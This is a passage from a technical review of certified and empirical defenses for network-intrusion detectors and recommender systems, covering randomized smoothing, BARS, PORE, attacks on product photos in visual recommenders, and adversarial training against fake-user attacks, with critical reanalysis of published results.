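|---|---|---|
| One of 600 bytes | 0.36 | Yes |
| One of 1,000 bytes | 0.57 | Yes |
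| One of 1,500 bytes | 0.88 | No |
| Two of 1,000 bytes | 1.13 | No |

The certificate covers more here than the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, which excluded even the single 1,000-byte packet, but it still covers only one or two packets. The detector may well catch the last two flows, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Extending the proof to the last row takes a lot of computation. Doubling σ would double R to 1.16, but only if the detector still gave the same answer 99% of the time under noise of about 2.5 packets and 1,000 bytes. At the original σ, p would have to be about 0.999997. Establishing that at Li's confidence level would require classifying roughly two million noisy copies and getting the same answer every time. With 200 copies, R can't exceed 0.46 even if all of them get the same answer, so the 1,000-byte packet would also fall outside. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems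 in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed to classify so many copies as the method's main weakness.

### Fitting the noise to traffic

Equal noise in every feature makes sense for colour values. It makes less sense for a row that mixes durations, byte counts and flags, because a detector may tolerate a large change in one and almost none in another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, therefore give each feature i its own noise level wᵢ. Their program first adjusts the relative levels so that noisy copies land close to the detector's decision boundary. Copies that the detector gets wrong pull the noise in, and copies that it gets right push it out. The program then scales all the levels together until the average certified radius stops growing. It repeats the process for each class of traffic. The guarantee covers every change δ for which

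$$\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i / w_i)^2} \;\le\; \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

so the certified region is a stretched ball, longer in the features where the fitted noise is larger.

Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three published systems: Kitsune, which detects anomalies; CADE, which detects traffic unlike any known class; and ACID, which classifies malicious traffic. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each sample. The table shows the mean certified radius, averaged over features and samples, counting wrong predictions as zero.

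| System and traffic | Plain smoothing | BARS, Gaussian noise | BARS, other noise shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, normal traffic (Mirai dataset) | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 |
| ACID, denial of service | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.186 |
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 |

BARS is also fast. Certifying 1,000 Kitsune samples took about 20 seconds with the most elaborate single noise shape and 13 seconds with plain smoothing. α-CROWN, which analyzes the network's internal calculations instead of sampling, took almost four hours.

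The last column needs some caution because, for noise that isn't Gaussian, the theorem compares the original flow under the fitted noise with the altered flow under a different noise, whose shape depends on the alteration. A defender doesn't know the alteration and will keep using the fitted noise, so the larger radii don't carry the ordinary guarantee. They do with Gaussian noise, where the gain on ACID's attack classes is 15% to 21%. Averaging over features can also hide that a region is narrow in the one feature an attacker finds easiest to change.

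For Kitsune, BARS certifies only the samples that the detector classifies as normal, so a large radius means that small changes to normal traffic won't set off a false alarm. It doesn't guarantee that Kitsune will still detect an attack altered to evade it. The ACID rows do bear on evasion, because there BARS certifies flows that belong to attack classes.

Wang and colleagues also retrained ACID on traffic with the fitted noise. For FTP password guessing, this cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 40%, while retraining with plain noise cut it to 48%. A second attack, which uses a generative network, still succeeded 85% of the time. Retraining therefore helped a good deal against PGD but little against the second attack. Certificates are supposed to remove this kind of uncertainty about whether a defense will work against a given attack.

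Li adds noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as the sizes of outgoing packets. The detectors are large language models that read flow statistics as text. When they were smoothed without further training, only 14% to 33% of flows were both correctly classified and certified in three of four cases. Training on noisy copies raised this to between 68% and 100% on two of three datasets. The third needed twice as many noisy copies to reach about 70%.

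Traffic has an advantage over images here because it has fewer features. With 14 controllable features, a radius of 0.19 covers changes of up to 0.05 in all of them at once. On the two easier datasets, Li certified 55% to 100% of flows at the corresponding radius.

Training the detector on the same kind of noise used in testing seems to have helped more than choosing the right features. A detector trained with noise only in the features an attacker can control abstained on up to 68% of flows when noise was added to all features, compared with 8% when the noise matched its training. When Li also trained the rival defense with noise in all features, the advantage of using only controllable features shrank to between 4 and 19 points on one dataset. Adding noise to a random set of features instead gave scores within 2 points on average. But a certificate for random features gives no guarantee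 against an attacker who controls other features, so two defenses with almost the same certified accuracy can offer very different protection.

Even with the right features, the certificate assumes that all other features stay fixed. An added packet also changes statistics to which Li adds no noise, such as the average gap between packets in both directions. If the detector uses such a statistic, the certificate does not cover the new flow, however large R is.

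### Impossible noise and real packets

Most of the noisy copies are impossible flows, such as one with 11.3 packets. The proof still covers the feasible flows in the ball, but the impossible copies may waste some of the radius. A developer might therefore be tempted to discard them and count votes among the rest.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that filtering out copies before the vote can invalidate the proof. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the survivors vote for one class. The usual formula would use p = 0.9, but only 9% of all copies survived and voted for that class. The share of survivors also changes as the input moves, which the formula does not account for. In their simplest counterexample, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. They also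 found label changes inside claimed radii for a published filter, but that filter was not for traffic.

Discarding noisy copies is safe if the permitted set is convex, meaning that every point between two permitted points is also permitted. The permitted set of flow statistics is not convex, because a flow can have 10 or 11 packets but not 10.5. A sound program can instead count discarded copies in the total, which usually gives a smaller radius, or repair each noisy copy by a fixed rule before classifying it, for example by rounding the packet count and recalculating the mean. The ordinary proof applies to the second method because the repair is part of the model.

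Neither alternative turns a limit on features into a limit on packets. Jin and Apostolaki raise this objection against BARS, whose guarantee they say a single dummy packet can escape. BARS certifies changes to features, so an operator can't enter a threat model such as "the attacker may add five packets and delay the rest by 10 milliseconds". For instance, inserting a packet into a short gap takes the attacker little effort but can sharply change the smallest time between packets. The number of added packets a certificate covers depends on the radius and the scaling, so an operator has to work it out for each flow.

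Jin and Apostolaki add that certified methods can't match the robustness that adversarial training achieves in tests, and they consider test results a better indication of real risk. Preferring test results is reasonable for an operator who faces known attacks.

In later work, *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024) enlarges the certified region and covers several distance measures, but it still certifies features. *CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, starts from what attackers do to packets. It distinguishes padding and delays, which add to existing values, from inserting dummy packets, which changes the sequence.

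Certified detectors have also failed in tests. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a new attack evaded both an empirically hardened detector and a certified one. This doesn't refute the certificate's mathematics, since an attack can succeed by leaving the certified region or by starting from a flow with little or no certified radius.

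### Certificates against fake users

A certificate against fake users has to limit the effect of changes to the training data. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that at least r of a user's top N items stay in the list after an attacker adds up to e fake users, whatever ratings those users give.

PORE draws a random sample of users and trains a small recommender only on their ratings, and by default it repeats this 100,000 times. Each small recommender votes for one item for every user in its sample, and each user receives the ten items with the most votes. If a sample contains no fake users, the attacker has no influence on its votes. On MovieLens-100k, a dataset of film ratings from 943 people, each sample has 200 users. If the attacker adds one fake user, 79% of samples contain no fake users. That share falls to about 30% with five fake users and about 9% with ten.

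The theorem turns these odds into a margin. With n genuine users and samples of s users, an item is sure to stay ahead of a particular rival if its share of the votes is larger by more than

$$m = \frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} - \frac{s}{n}$$

On MovieLens-100k, m is 0.057 for one fake user, 0.129 for two and 0.219 for three. Each person appears in only 21% of the samples, so no item's share can exceed 0.21. That is below m for three fake users, so this comparison guarantees nothing in that case. PORE can guarantee more by considering several items together, because an attacker who wants to push out several genuine items needs several replacements and has to divide the available votes among them.

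Jia and colleagues also extended an existing proof for classifiers, which can consider only one item at a time. On the larger MovieLens-10M dataset, its guarantee fell to zero with a single fake user, while PORE's did not. PORE uses the same technique of voting over random samples as classification, but it needed a new proof for lists to give a useful guarantee.

PORE does little harm to ordinary performance. On MovieLens-1M, the share of the top ten items that matched users' held-out ratings fell from 27.0% to 26.3% with an item-similarity method and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% with BPR. PORE does require more computation, since training time grows in proportion to the number of small recommenders. For MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000. The certificate also requires an initial set of ratings without fake users, which an operator already under attack may not have.

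*On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023) offers a different kind of proof. It concerns recommenders that repeatedly mix each user's embedding with those of the items the user chose. The defense limits the influence of any item whose embedding is further than λ from the user's. If an attacker changes the interactions around a user or item by at most a fraction ε of their original number, mainly by adding new ones, then for a typical two-layer model the predicted score z changes to ẑ with

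$$|\ln \hat z - \ln z| \le \tfrac{10}{3}\,\lambda\varepsilon$$

At the default settings, λ = 2 and ε = 0.6, the right-hand side is 4, so the bound permits a score to change by a factor of about 55, enough to reorder almost any list. The measured protection was much better. On the LastFM music dataset, the attack improved the target item's rank by an average of 81.7% without the defense and 18.0% with it. An item in 100th place would move to about 18th without the defense and 82nd with it. However, the attack was prepared against an undefended model, so one designed for this defense might do better. A smaller λ tightens the bound but makes recommendations less accurate. The defense adds a modest amount of computation.

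Neither proof covers an attacker who buys fake accounts to promote one product. The graph proof covers item promotion, but it assumes that the attacker edits interactions after training, and fake accounts also change what the model learns. PORE covers fake accounts, but not promotion. Even if it guarantees that nine of every user's ten items survive (r = 9), the attacker's product could take the tenth place for every user. This case needs a certified upper limit on how many genuine users see the promoted item, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

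## Experiments that place robust image models inside visual recommenders

PORE and the graph proof limit what an attacker can achieve by changing the record of users' choices, but they don't cover a seller who alters a product photo. That threat allows the most direct test of defense transfer, in which researchers place an image model adversarially trained for classification inside a recommender and attack the photos.

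### A robust ResNet50 as the feature extractor

The usual test system is Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking (VBPR), which adds a visual term to the embedding score:

$$s(u,i) = p_u \cdot q_i + \theta_u \cdot (E\varphi_i) + b_{ui}$$

Here φᵢ is the list of features that a pretrained image model extracts from the photo of item i. The matrix E compresses φᵢ to a shorter list, θᵤ describes the user's visual taste, and b collects general preferences, such as an item's overall popularity. VBPR learns everything except φᵢ.

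*An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) compared three versions of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, all trained on ImageNet. One was trained normally, one with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and one with free adversarial training, a faster variant that uses each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Each version supplied 2,048 features per photo to three recommenders: VBPR, a factorization machine (FM), and AMR, an adversarially trained form of VBPR. The data were clothing choices from Amazon Men, Amazon Women and Tradesy, a second-hand marketplace.

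The simulated attacker tried to promote a whole category of products. On Amazon Men, it altered sandal photos so that ResNet50 would classify them as running shoes, which were recommended more than four times as often as sandals. The attacker knew the weights of each ResNet50, including the hardened ones. The attacks were PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step instead of PGD's several small ones. Anelli and colleagues then trained a new recommender on the altered photos, so the attack could affect both its training and its rankings.

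They measured the attack's effect on classification, image features and recommendations. The success rate is the share of altered photos that ResNet50 assigns to the target category. Feature loss is the mean squared difference between a photo's features before and after the attack. The category hit ratio (CHR@20) measures how much of a user's top 20 the attacked category fills, averaged over users. Its formula gives a fraction, but the published values exceed 1 and grow with the length of the list, so they must be the average number of places the category fills. The table shows results for VBPR on Amazon Men, with feature loss multiplied by 1,000.

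| Attack on the sandal photos | Feature loss, ordinary ResNet50 | CHR@20, ordinary ResNet50 | Feature loss, adversarially trained | CHR@20, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.64 | – | 0.30 |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 14.1 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 36.3 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 36.9 | 1.09 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 135.0 | 1.57 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20.5 | 0.60 | 2.80 | 0.67 |

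The stronger PGD attack raised the sandals' exposure from 0.64 places to 1.57 without a defense, and from 0.30 to 0.62 with adversarial training. Anelli and colleagues conclude that hardening the image model protects classification well but does not guarantee protection for the recommender.

They also found that an attack's success at fooling the classifier poorly predicts its effect on the ranking. This is to be expected, since an image's features can move while its class label stays fixed, or the reverse. The Carlini–Wagner attack got the ordinary ResNet50 to misclassify 89% of the sandals as running shoes, yet the sandals' exposure fell slightly. Anelli and colleagues consider feature loss the better predictor, which it is, though it is not sufficient. FGSM at 8/255 and PGD at 4/255 moved the undefended features by almost the same amount, but only PGD raised exposure, so the direction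 of the shift evidently matters too.

### How much of the doubling is due to the attack

The conclusion that protection isn't guaranteed is correct, but the results for PGD at 8/255 don't support the stronger claim that the defense failed. The last column of the table below gives the share of the attack's damage to the VBPR ranking that adversarial training removed.

| Dataset and attacked category | Success rate without and with defense | CHR@20 before and after attack, no defense | CHR@20 before and after attack, defended | Ranking damage removed |
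|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men, sandals | 100%, 24% | 0.64, 1.57 | 0.30, 0.62 | 66% |
| Amazon Women, T-shirts | 100%, 4% | 0.44, 1.45 | 0.51, 0.64 | 87% |
| Tradesy, suits | 100%, 47% | 0.41, 1.70 | 0.30, 0.47 | 86% |

Attacked sandals got 60% less exposure with the defense than without it, and about as much as unaltered sandals got in the undefended system. On Tradesy, the defense protected rankings better than labels, cutting the damage to the ranking by 86% and the attack's successes against the classifier by 53%. On the two Amazon datasets, it protected labels somewhat better.

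It is also doubtful that the attack caused exposure to double from 0.30 to about 0.62, because a larger disturbance of the features should then have caused a larger rise. Feature loss in the defended system varied about 85-fold between attacks, but exposure stayed between 0.59 and 0.67, which makes the 0.30 for unaltered photos the outlier.

Other measurements from the same runs support the same conclusion. Recall@20 is the share of users whose held-out purchase appears in their top 20. For VBPR with the adversarially trained ResNet50, it was 0.0193 on unaltered photos, but 0.0129 under PGD and 0.0124 under Carlini–Wagner. With the ordinary ResNet50, it stayed between 0.0126 and 0.0132 throughout. Sandals filled less than one place in twenty, so altering their photos is very unlikely to have eliminated a third of the recommender's correct recommendations across all products. The gap is even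 stranger for AMR with the adversarially trained ResNet50, which recommended only 224 different products across all users on unaltered photos, compared with 1,496 under PGD.

The difference between the clean and attacked runs of the defended system therefore probably has a cause other than the attack. It could be a difference in the set-up or chance variation between training runs, since each attacked figure comes from a newly trained model. Training several models on unaltered photos would show how much exposure varies without an attack. If the usual clean level is near 0.6, the attack had almost no effect on the defended system, but if it is 0.30, the attack doubled the sandals' exposure.

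The same clean run also supports the finding that the adversarially trained ResNet50 made VBPR's ordinary recommendations about 50% more accurate, which deserves equal caution. With that ResNet50, AMR's recall on clean photos fell by only about 5%.

FM seemed to resist the attacks best, but its stability is little evidence about defenses because FM ignores the photos that the attacks alter. Its exposure figures changed by an average of 8.66% under the most effective attack, compared with 127.02% for VBPR. Its recall on Amazon Men was 0.0027, which is what 20 products drawn at random from the catalogue of 7,371 would achieve.

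### The extended study

*A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation against Adversarial Manipulation* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) again reported "alarming risks" in relying on a hardened image model. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, a dissertation by co-author Merra (2021), describes an extended experiment with five recommenders and an attack budget of 4/255. For VBPR on Amazon Men with adversarial training, exposure rose from 0.31 on clean photos to between 0.62 and 0.69 under attack.

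These results repeat the earlier pattern but don't independently confirm it. For several of the attacked VBPR runs, a second measure, which gives more weight to higher places in the list, matches the 2020 figures to four decimal places, so these appear to be the same runs. The oddity in the clean run also remains, with recall falling by an average of 45% under attack in the defended VBPR system but rising by 2% in the undefended one. Merra marks many of the exposure changes as statistically significant, but a test that compares two trained models can't show whether a third model, trained on clean photos, would also give 0.31.

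The two added recommenders are more informative. Attentive collaborative filtering (ACF) uses a grid of features from different parts of the photo and weighs the items the user chose before. Even without a defense, the attacks changed its exposure figures by only 0.79% on average. DVBPR trains its own image network together with the recommender, so the attacker had to prepare the photos on ResNet50 and rely on the attack transferring to DVBPR's network. The attack failed on Amazon Men, where exposure fell, but on Amazon Women the Carlini–Wagner photos raised exposure from 0.78 to 0.90.

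Merra also found that a defense can seem to work when only the top of the recommendation list is checked, yet fail further down. On Amazon Women, AMR with an adversarially trained ResNet50 seemed well protected in the top 20, but in the top 100 the Carlini–Wagner attack increased the promoted category's places by about 22%.

### Training the recommender against shifted features

Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR) hardens the recommender and leaves the image model unchanged. Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, showed that small perturbations could reverse VBPR's ranking of Pinterest images. AMR works like APR, but during training it perturbs the photo features φ instead of the embeddings. The norm ball is therefore around φ, but a seller changes the photo itself, and a tiny change in pixels can become a large change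 in φ after passing through the image model.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the mismatch. On Amazon Men, PGD at 8/255 produced a feature loss of 0.135 per feature (135 in the table above), which corresponds to a distance of about 17 over 2,048 features. *Denoise to Protect* (Merra, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), a later study on a larger version of the same data, trained AMR with a budget of 1. If the distance and the budget are in the same units, the attack moves the features far outside the region that AMR trained on. With the adversarially trained ResNet50, the distance is only about 0.8, though part of that drop may reflect a change in the features' overall scale.

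This would explain why AMR did so badly with an ordinary ResNet50, where the stronger PGD attack raised the sandals' exposure from 0.39 to 2.13 places, a larger rise than in plain VBPR. It would also suggest using both defenses together, but the results of doing so are mixed. With an adversarially trained ResNet50 and the same attack, exposure on Amazon Men was 0.43 in AMR and 0.62 in VBPR, and on Tradesy it was 0.35 and 0.47. On Amazon Women, the combination brought no such gain.

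### Attacks aimed at the ranking

Anelli and colleagues' attacks try to change an item's ranking indirectly, by changing its apparent category. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, distinguish these attacks from ones that target the ranker itself. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, introduced attacks that target the ranker and tested several defenses against them.

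Their experiment tests new items, whose rankings depend most on their photos. For each user, an ordinary recommender first selects 1,000 suitable products. The program then adds one new item, and a visual recommender ranks the whole set. The hit rate (HR@5) is the share of users for whom the new item ranks in the top five. The experiment doesn't retrain the model between measurements, so chance differences between training runs can't explain its results, though they might explain those in the study by Anelli and colleagues.

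The attackers differ in what they know. An insider knows the model and every user's embedding, and can adjust a photo to raise its score for all users. Liu and Larson consider this attacker unrealistic but use it as an upper bound. An expert knows only the image model and makes the photo's features resemble those of a bestseller. A third attacker has no technical knowledge and includes a bestseller in the photo.

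| HR@5 of the new item | VBPR, Amazon Men | AMR, Amazon Men | VBPR, Tradesy | AMR, Tradesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
| Insider | 0.2678 | 0.7476 | 0.0783 | 0.2858 |
| Expert | 0.0150 | 0.0185 | 0.0048 | 0.0039 |
| Bestseller in the picture | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |

AMR gave no protection against the insider attack. It put the altered item in the top five for three quarters of Amazon Men users, nearly three times as many as VBPR did. Against the expert attack, the two were about equal. AMR did improve ordinary recommendations, raising the hit rate for normal test items on Amazon Men from 0.0191 to 0.0289. If AMR relies more on the photos, that could explain both the better recommendations and the greater influence of altered photos, but Liu and Larson did not test this.

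The budget in these tests was 32/255, four times the usual one, and changes of that size can be visible. VBPR was also vulnerable at a smaller budget. In a test with 100 items on Amazon Men, the insider reached a hit rate of 0.29 at 4/255 and 0.36 at 32/255. DVBPR was much more sensitive to the budget, with a hit rate of 0.005 at 4/255 and 0.70 at 32/255. Its resistance in Merra's experiment may partly reflect the attacker's lack of access to its image network.

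Liu and Larson also tried JPEG compression and storing colours with fewer bits, two simple ways to erase small perturbations. They counted a defense as successful if it lowered the altered item's hit rate to that of a normal new item. Against the insider, the defenses succeeded in only one of twelve combinations of recommender, dataset and method. The expert's photos were easier to neutralize, but sometimes only at settings that would leave little of the product visible. Compression doesn't affect the third attack, because the picture it uses contains no perturbation to erase. That picture also lies outside any small norm ball, since a seller can choose an entirely different photo. On DVBPR, it raised the hit rate on Amazon Men from 0.0010 to 0.0181, an increase of about 580 users.

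The most practical defense in their paper is for a marketplace to forbid sellers from changing a product's photo once sales begin. This confines the attack to new products.

Attacks on the category label had little effect in the same set-up. Liu and Larson's FGSM and PGD attacks on the classifier raised the hit rate by at most 0.018, while their insider attack raised it by at least 0.076. Anelli and colleagues therefore tested the hardened ResNet50 against a fairly weak kind of attack on rankings. Neither study attacked the ranking directly while the hardened ResNet50 supplied VBPR's image features, which is the obvious next experiment. The hardened model should help there too, because it limits how far a small change to a photo can move the features, but it could remove much less of the damage than the 66% to 87% in the second table.

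### Cleaning and screening the photos

Another approach is to repair photos before they reach the image model. Merra and colleagues' Adversarial Image Denoiser (AiD) is a neural network that estimates the perturbation in a photo and subtracts it. It trains on pairs of clean and attacked photos. Its loss starts as the distance between the features of the clean photo and those of the repaired one. Halfway through training, the loss gains a second term, the average squared change in users' predicted scores. Together, these terms train the denoiser to preserve what the recommender uses. AiD leaves the image model and the recommender unchanged, so an operator could add it to an existing system.

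The test attacks were the insider attack and a faster version that uses only the sign of the gradient. The figures below give the average rise in an attacked item's score at a budget of 4/255 with one step.

| Dataset and attack | VBPR | AMR | VBPR with AiD | AMR with AiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Boys & Girls, insider | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Amazon Boys & Girls, sign | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
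| Amazon Men, insider | 2.22 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Amazon Men, sign | 2.24 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Pinterest, insider | 1.91 | 1.31 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Pinterest, sign | 1.89 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

AiD reduced the rise in score in every case, by 31% to 83% when added to VBPR. AMR alone made the rise larger in three of the six cases. Scores from separately trained models may not be on the same scale, so Merra and colleagues also compared the attack's relative effect on how often the item reached the top 50. On Amazon Men, this effect was 8% to 9% of its undefended size with AiD and 43% to 48% with AMR. AMR therefore gave some protection here, unlike in Liu and Larson's experiment. With the sign attack on Boys & Girls, AMR protected better than AiD, reducing the effect to 30% of its undefended size, compared with 69% for AiD.

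The exception is Pinterest, where the relative effect of the sign attack was 3.3 times its undefended size with AiD and 11.9 times with AMR. Merra and colleagues point out that the attacks had little effect on the undefended Pinterest rankings. With such a small baseline, a minor change can produce a large ratio, so these figures are weak evidence that the defenses did harm.

A greater concern is that AiD was tested on the same kinds of attack it was trained on. Merra and colleagues attacked the photos of 200 items per dataset with the two methods, then used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the results rest on 20 test items per dataset. The attacker also prepared the photos without accounting for AiD. AiD is a neural network with usable gradients, so an attacker who knew its weights could run PGD through AiD, the image model and the recommender together.

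*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in September 2025) presents a defense that both cleans photos and detects altered ones. A denoising network produces a cleaned copy of each photo, and a second network measures how much the copy differs from the original. A large difference suggests that someone altered the photo. The two networks are trained together. In use, the defense can also randomly resize and pad each cleaned photo, which makes precisely tuned perturbations less reliable.

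Yin and colleagues tested the system with VBPR on Amazon Men and Amazon Fashion, mainly against FGSM and PGD attacks meant to disrupt the ranking in general. They report that it outperformed existing defenses and detected altered photos with high accuracy. Their attacker knows the recommender, the purchase data and the image model's architecture, but isn't assumed to know the denoiser or detector. Liu and Larson had already warned that an attacker who knows how a photo filter works can design the attack to evade it too. Detection is still useful to a marketplace, which can hold a suspicious photo for inspection instead of relying on an automatic repair. As in intrusion detection, the false-alarm rate would need to be low, because most uploads are honest.

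Newer attacks combine photos with other inputs. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines altered photos with manipulated user interactions, and *Beyond Covers and Titles* cites VenomRec, a poisoning attack that promotes items in recommenders built on multimodal language models. A hardened image model or a denoiser can protect only the photo input against such attacks.

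## Experiments with adversarial training against fake users

To defend collaborative filtering against fake accounts, researchers adapted adversarial training to embeddings. This is the main case in which the method used for images carries over to recommenders. In most tests, the best version removes between about a third and nine tenths of an attack's effect, and it also improves ordinary recommendations. However, some of the evidence comes from weak attacks, and adversarial training barely helped in one less favourable set-up.

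### Embeddings in place of pixels

He, He and colleagues (2018) observed in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* that BPR, the pairwise ranking loss, trains a classifier. Given a user, a chosen item and another item, the model predicts which item should score higher. Small input changes fool image classifiers, so similar changes might fool this one. Because its inputs are ID numbers, He and colleagues perturbed the embeddings instead.

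They first trained a recommender with BPR on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, and then shifted every embedding by a distance of 0.4. Random shifts lowered NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more weight to higher ranks, by 1.6%, while shifts chosen to increase the loss lowered it by 21.2%.

Adversarial personalized ranking (APR) trains against such shifts. Written out for a user u, a chosen item i and another item j, its loss is

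$$-\ln \sigma\big(s(u,i) - s(u,j)\big) \;-\; \lambda \ln \sigma\big(s_\Delta(u,i) - s_\Delta(u,j)\big) \;+\; \lambda_\Theta \|\Theta\|^2$$

The second term is the BPR loss again, with scores s_Δ computed from shifted embeddings, and the third discourages long embeddings. The shift for each embedding is

$$\Delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\Gamma}{\|\Gamma\|}$$

where Γ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding.

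The user from the first section is at (0.9, 0.1), an item the user chose is at (1.0, 0.2), and another item is at (0.1, 1.0). The items score 0.92 and 0.19, and the BPR loss is 0.39. With ε = 0.2, the worst shift moves the user to about (0.75, 0.23), the chosen item to (0.80, 0.18) and the other item to (0.30, 1.02). The scores become 0.64 and 0.46, and the loss rises to 0.61. The chosen item still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.73 to 0.18. APR adjusts the original embeddings to lower both losses, which widens the gap.

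APR takes one gradient step to find the perturbation, where the image recipe usually takes ten. It also starts from embeddings that BPR has already trained, because He and colleagues consider the perturbation useful only once the model has begun to overfit. The most important difference is that APR perturbs the model's own parameters. It is therefore closely related to sharpness-aware minimization, a general training method that looks for parameters where nearby parameters also give a low loss. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) builds on that connection with a variant of APR called SharpCF.

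That kinship may explain why APR improves ordinary performance, while adversarial training on images usually lowers clean accuracy. He and colleagues emphasized this improvement first, reporting that APR beat BPR by a relative average of 11.2% across three datasets. They argued that if a tiny shift can ruin a model's rankings, the model has probably overfitted its training data.

The connection with fake users is less direct. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) suggests that embeddings might change in a similar way when new users or products arrive and the operator updates the model, though its perturbations don't represent an intruder editing the embeddings. The paper also reports that multi-step perturbations do more harm than single-step ones of the same size, so APR's single-step perturbations may be too weak for effective training. But a model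 that resists stronger embedding attacks may still be vulnerable to better fake profiles.

### Later versions

Adversarial poisoning training (APT), which Chenwang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this mismatch between embedding shifts and fake accounts. It adds simulated fake users to the training data, so the model trains on something closer to the real threat. Geiping and colleagues did much the same for image classifiers.

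*Improving the Shortest Plank* proposes vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) to address APR's use of one perturbation size, ε, for all users. A large ε can worsen recommendations for users the attack would never have reached, while a small one protects the others too little. The paper checked ten times during training whether a promoted item had entered each Gowalla user's top 50. Most users were unaffected at every check, and almost none were affected at all ten. Users with a low training loss, whose choices the model fitted closely, were more likely to be affected. This makes sense because a model that fits a user's history closely is also more likely to pick up a false pattern linking that history to the promoted item.

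VAT therefore aims to give low-loss users larger perturbations. With L_u for a user's loss and L̄ for the average, it multiplies a common size ρ by

$$g(L_u) = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar L}{L_u - \bar L}\right)$$

As printed, though, this formula does the opposite. A user with half the average loss gets a perturbation of 0.12ρ, and a user with twice the average gets 0.73ρ. The code used in the experiments may use a different formula. If it doesn't, VAT's good results can't be due to extra protection for low-loss users.

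PamaCF (personalized magnitude adversarial collaborative filtering) is a later method from the same research group. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, scale each perturbation to the length of the user's embedding. The flaw they address is that the same shift can overwhelm a short embedding and hardly affect a long one. In one illustration, five users' embeddings had lengths from 2.1 to 11.9, and the users tolerated different amounts of perturbation before their recommendations got worse. PamaCF multiplies ρ by

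$$c(u) = \sigma\left(\frac{\|p_u\| - \overline{\|p\|}}{\overline{\|p\|}}\right)$$

where the bar marks the average length over all users. A user of average length gets 0.5ρ, and one with an embedding twice as long gets 0.73ρ.

### Results against fake users

The VAT and PamaCF papers use the same tests. The attacker adds fake users equal to 1% of the user base to promote five unpopular items. Both papers measure the share of genuine users who find a promoted item in their top 50, excluding those who had already chosen it. Without an attack this share is 0.000%, so a lower share under attack means less damage. The random and bandwagon attacks follow simple rules, while DP and Rev optimize the fake profiles. The recommender in the table is matrix factorization, the plain dot-product design.

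| Dataset and attack | No defense | SharpCF | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148% | 0.204% | 0.201% | 0.121% | 0.070% |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.169% | 0.184% | 0.101% | 0.064% |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201% | 0.303% | 0.034% | 0.028% | 0.021% |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246% | 0.350% | 0.261% | 0.103% | 0.079% |
| Yelp, random | 0.035% | 0.034% | 0.012% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
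| Yelp, bandwagon | 0.073% | 0.072% | 0.057% | 0.040% | 0.028% |
| Yelp, DP | 0.223% | 0.226% | 0.185% | 0.142% | 0.135% |
| Yelp, Rev | 0.153% | 0.152% | 0.098% | 0.090% | 0.045% |

PamaCF removed between 40% and 90% of the damage. With LightGCN, a recommender that mixes each user's embedding with those of the items the user chose, it removed between 50% and 77% on Gowalla. It did worst with a recommender that replaces the dot product with a neural network, where it removed only 11% of the damage from the Rev attack.

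Plain APR was much less reliable. In three of the four Gowalla tests, promoted items reached more users with APR than without it, though the error bars are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation on MIND, a news dataset, where exposure under the random attack rose from 0.032% to 0.083%, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.013 percentage points. Plain APR therefore isn't a dependable defense against fake users, even though it helped in all four Yelp tests.

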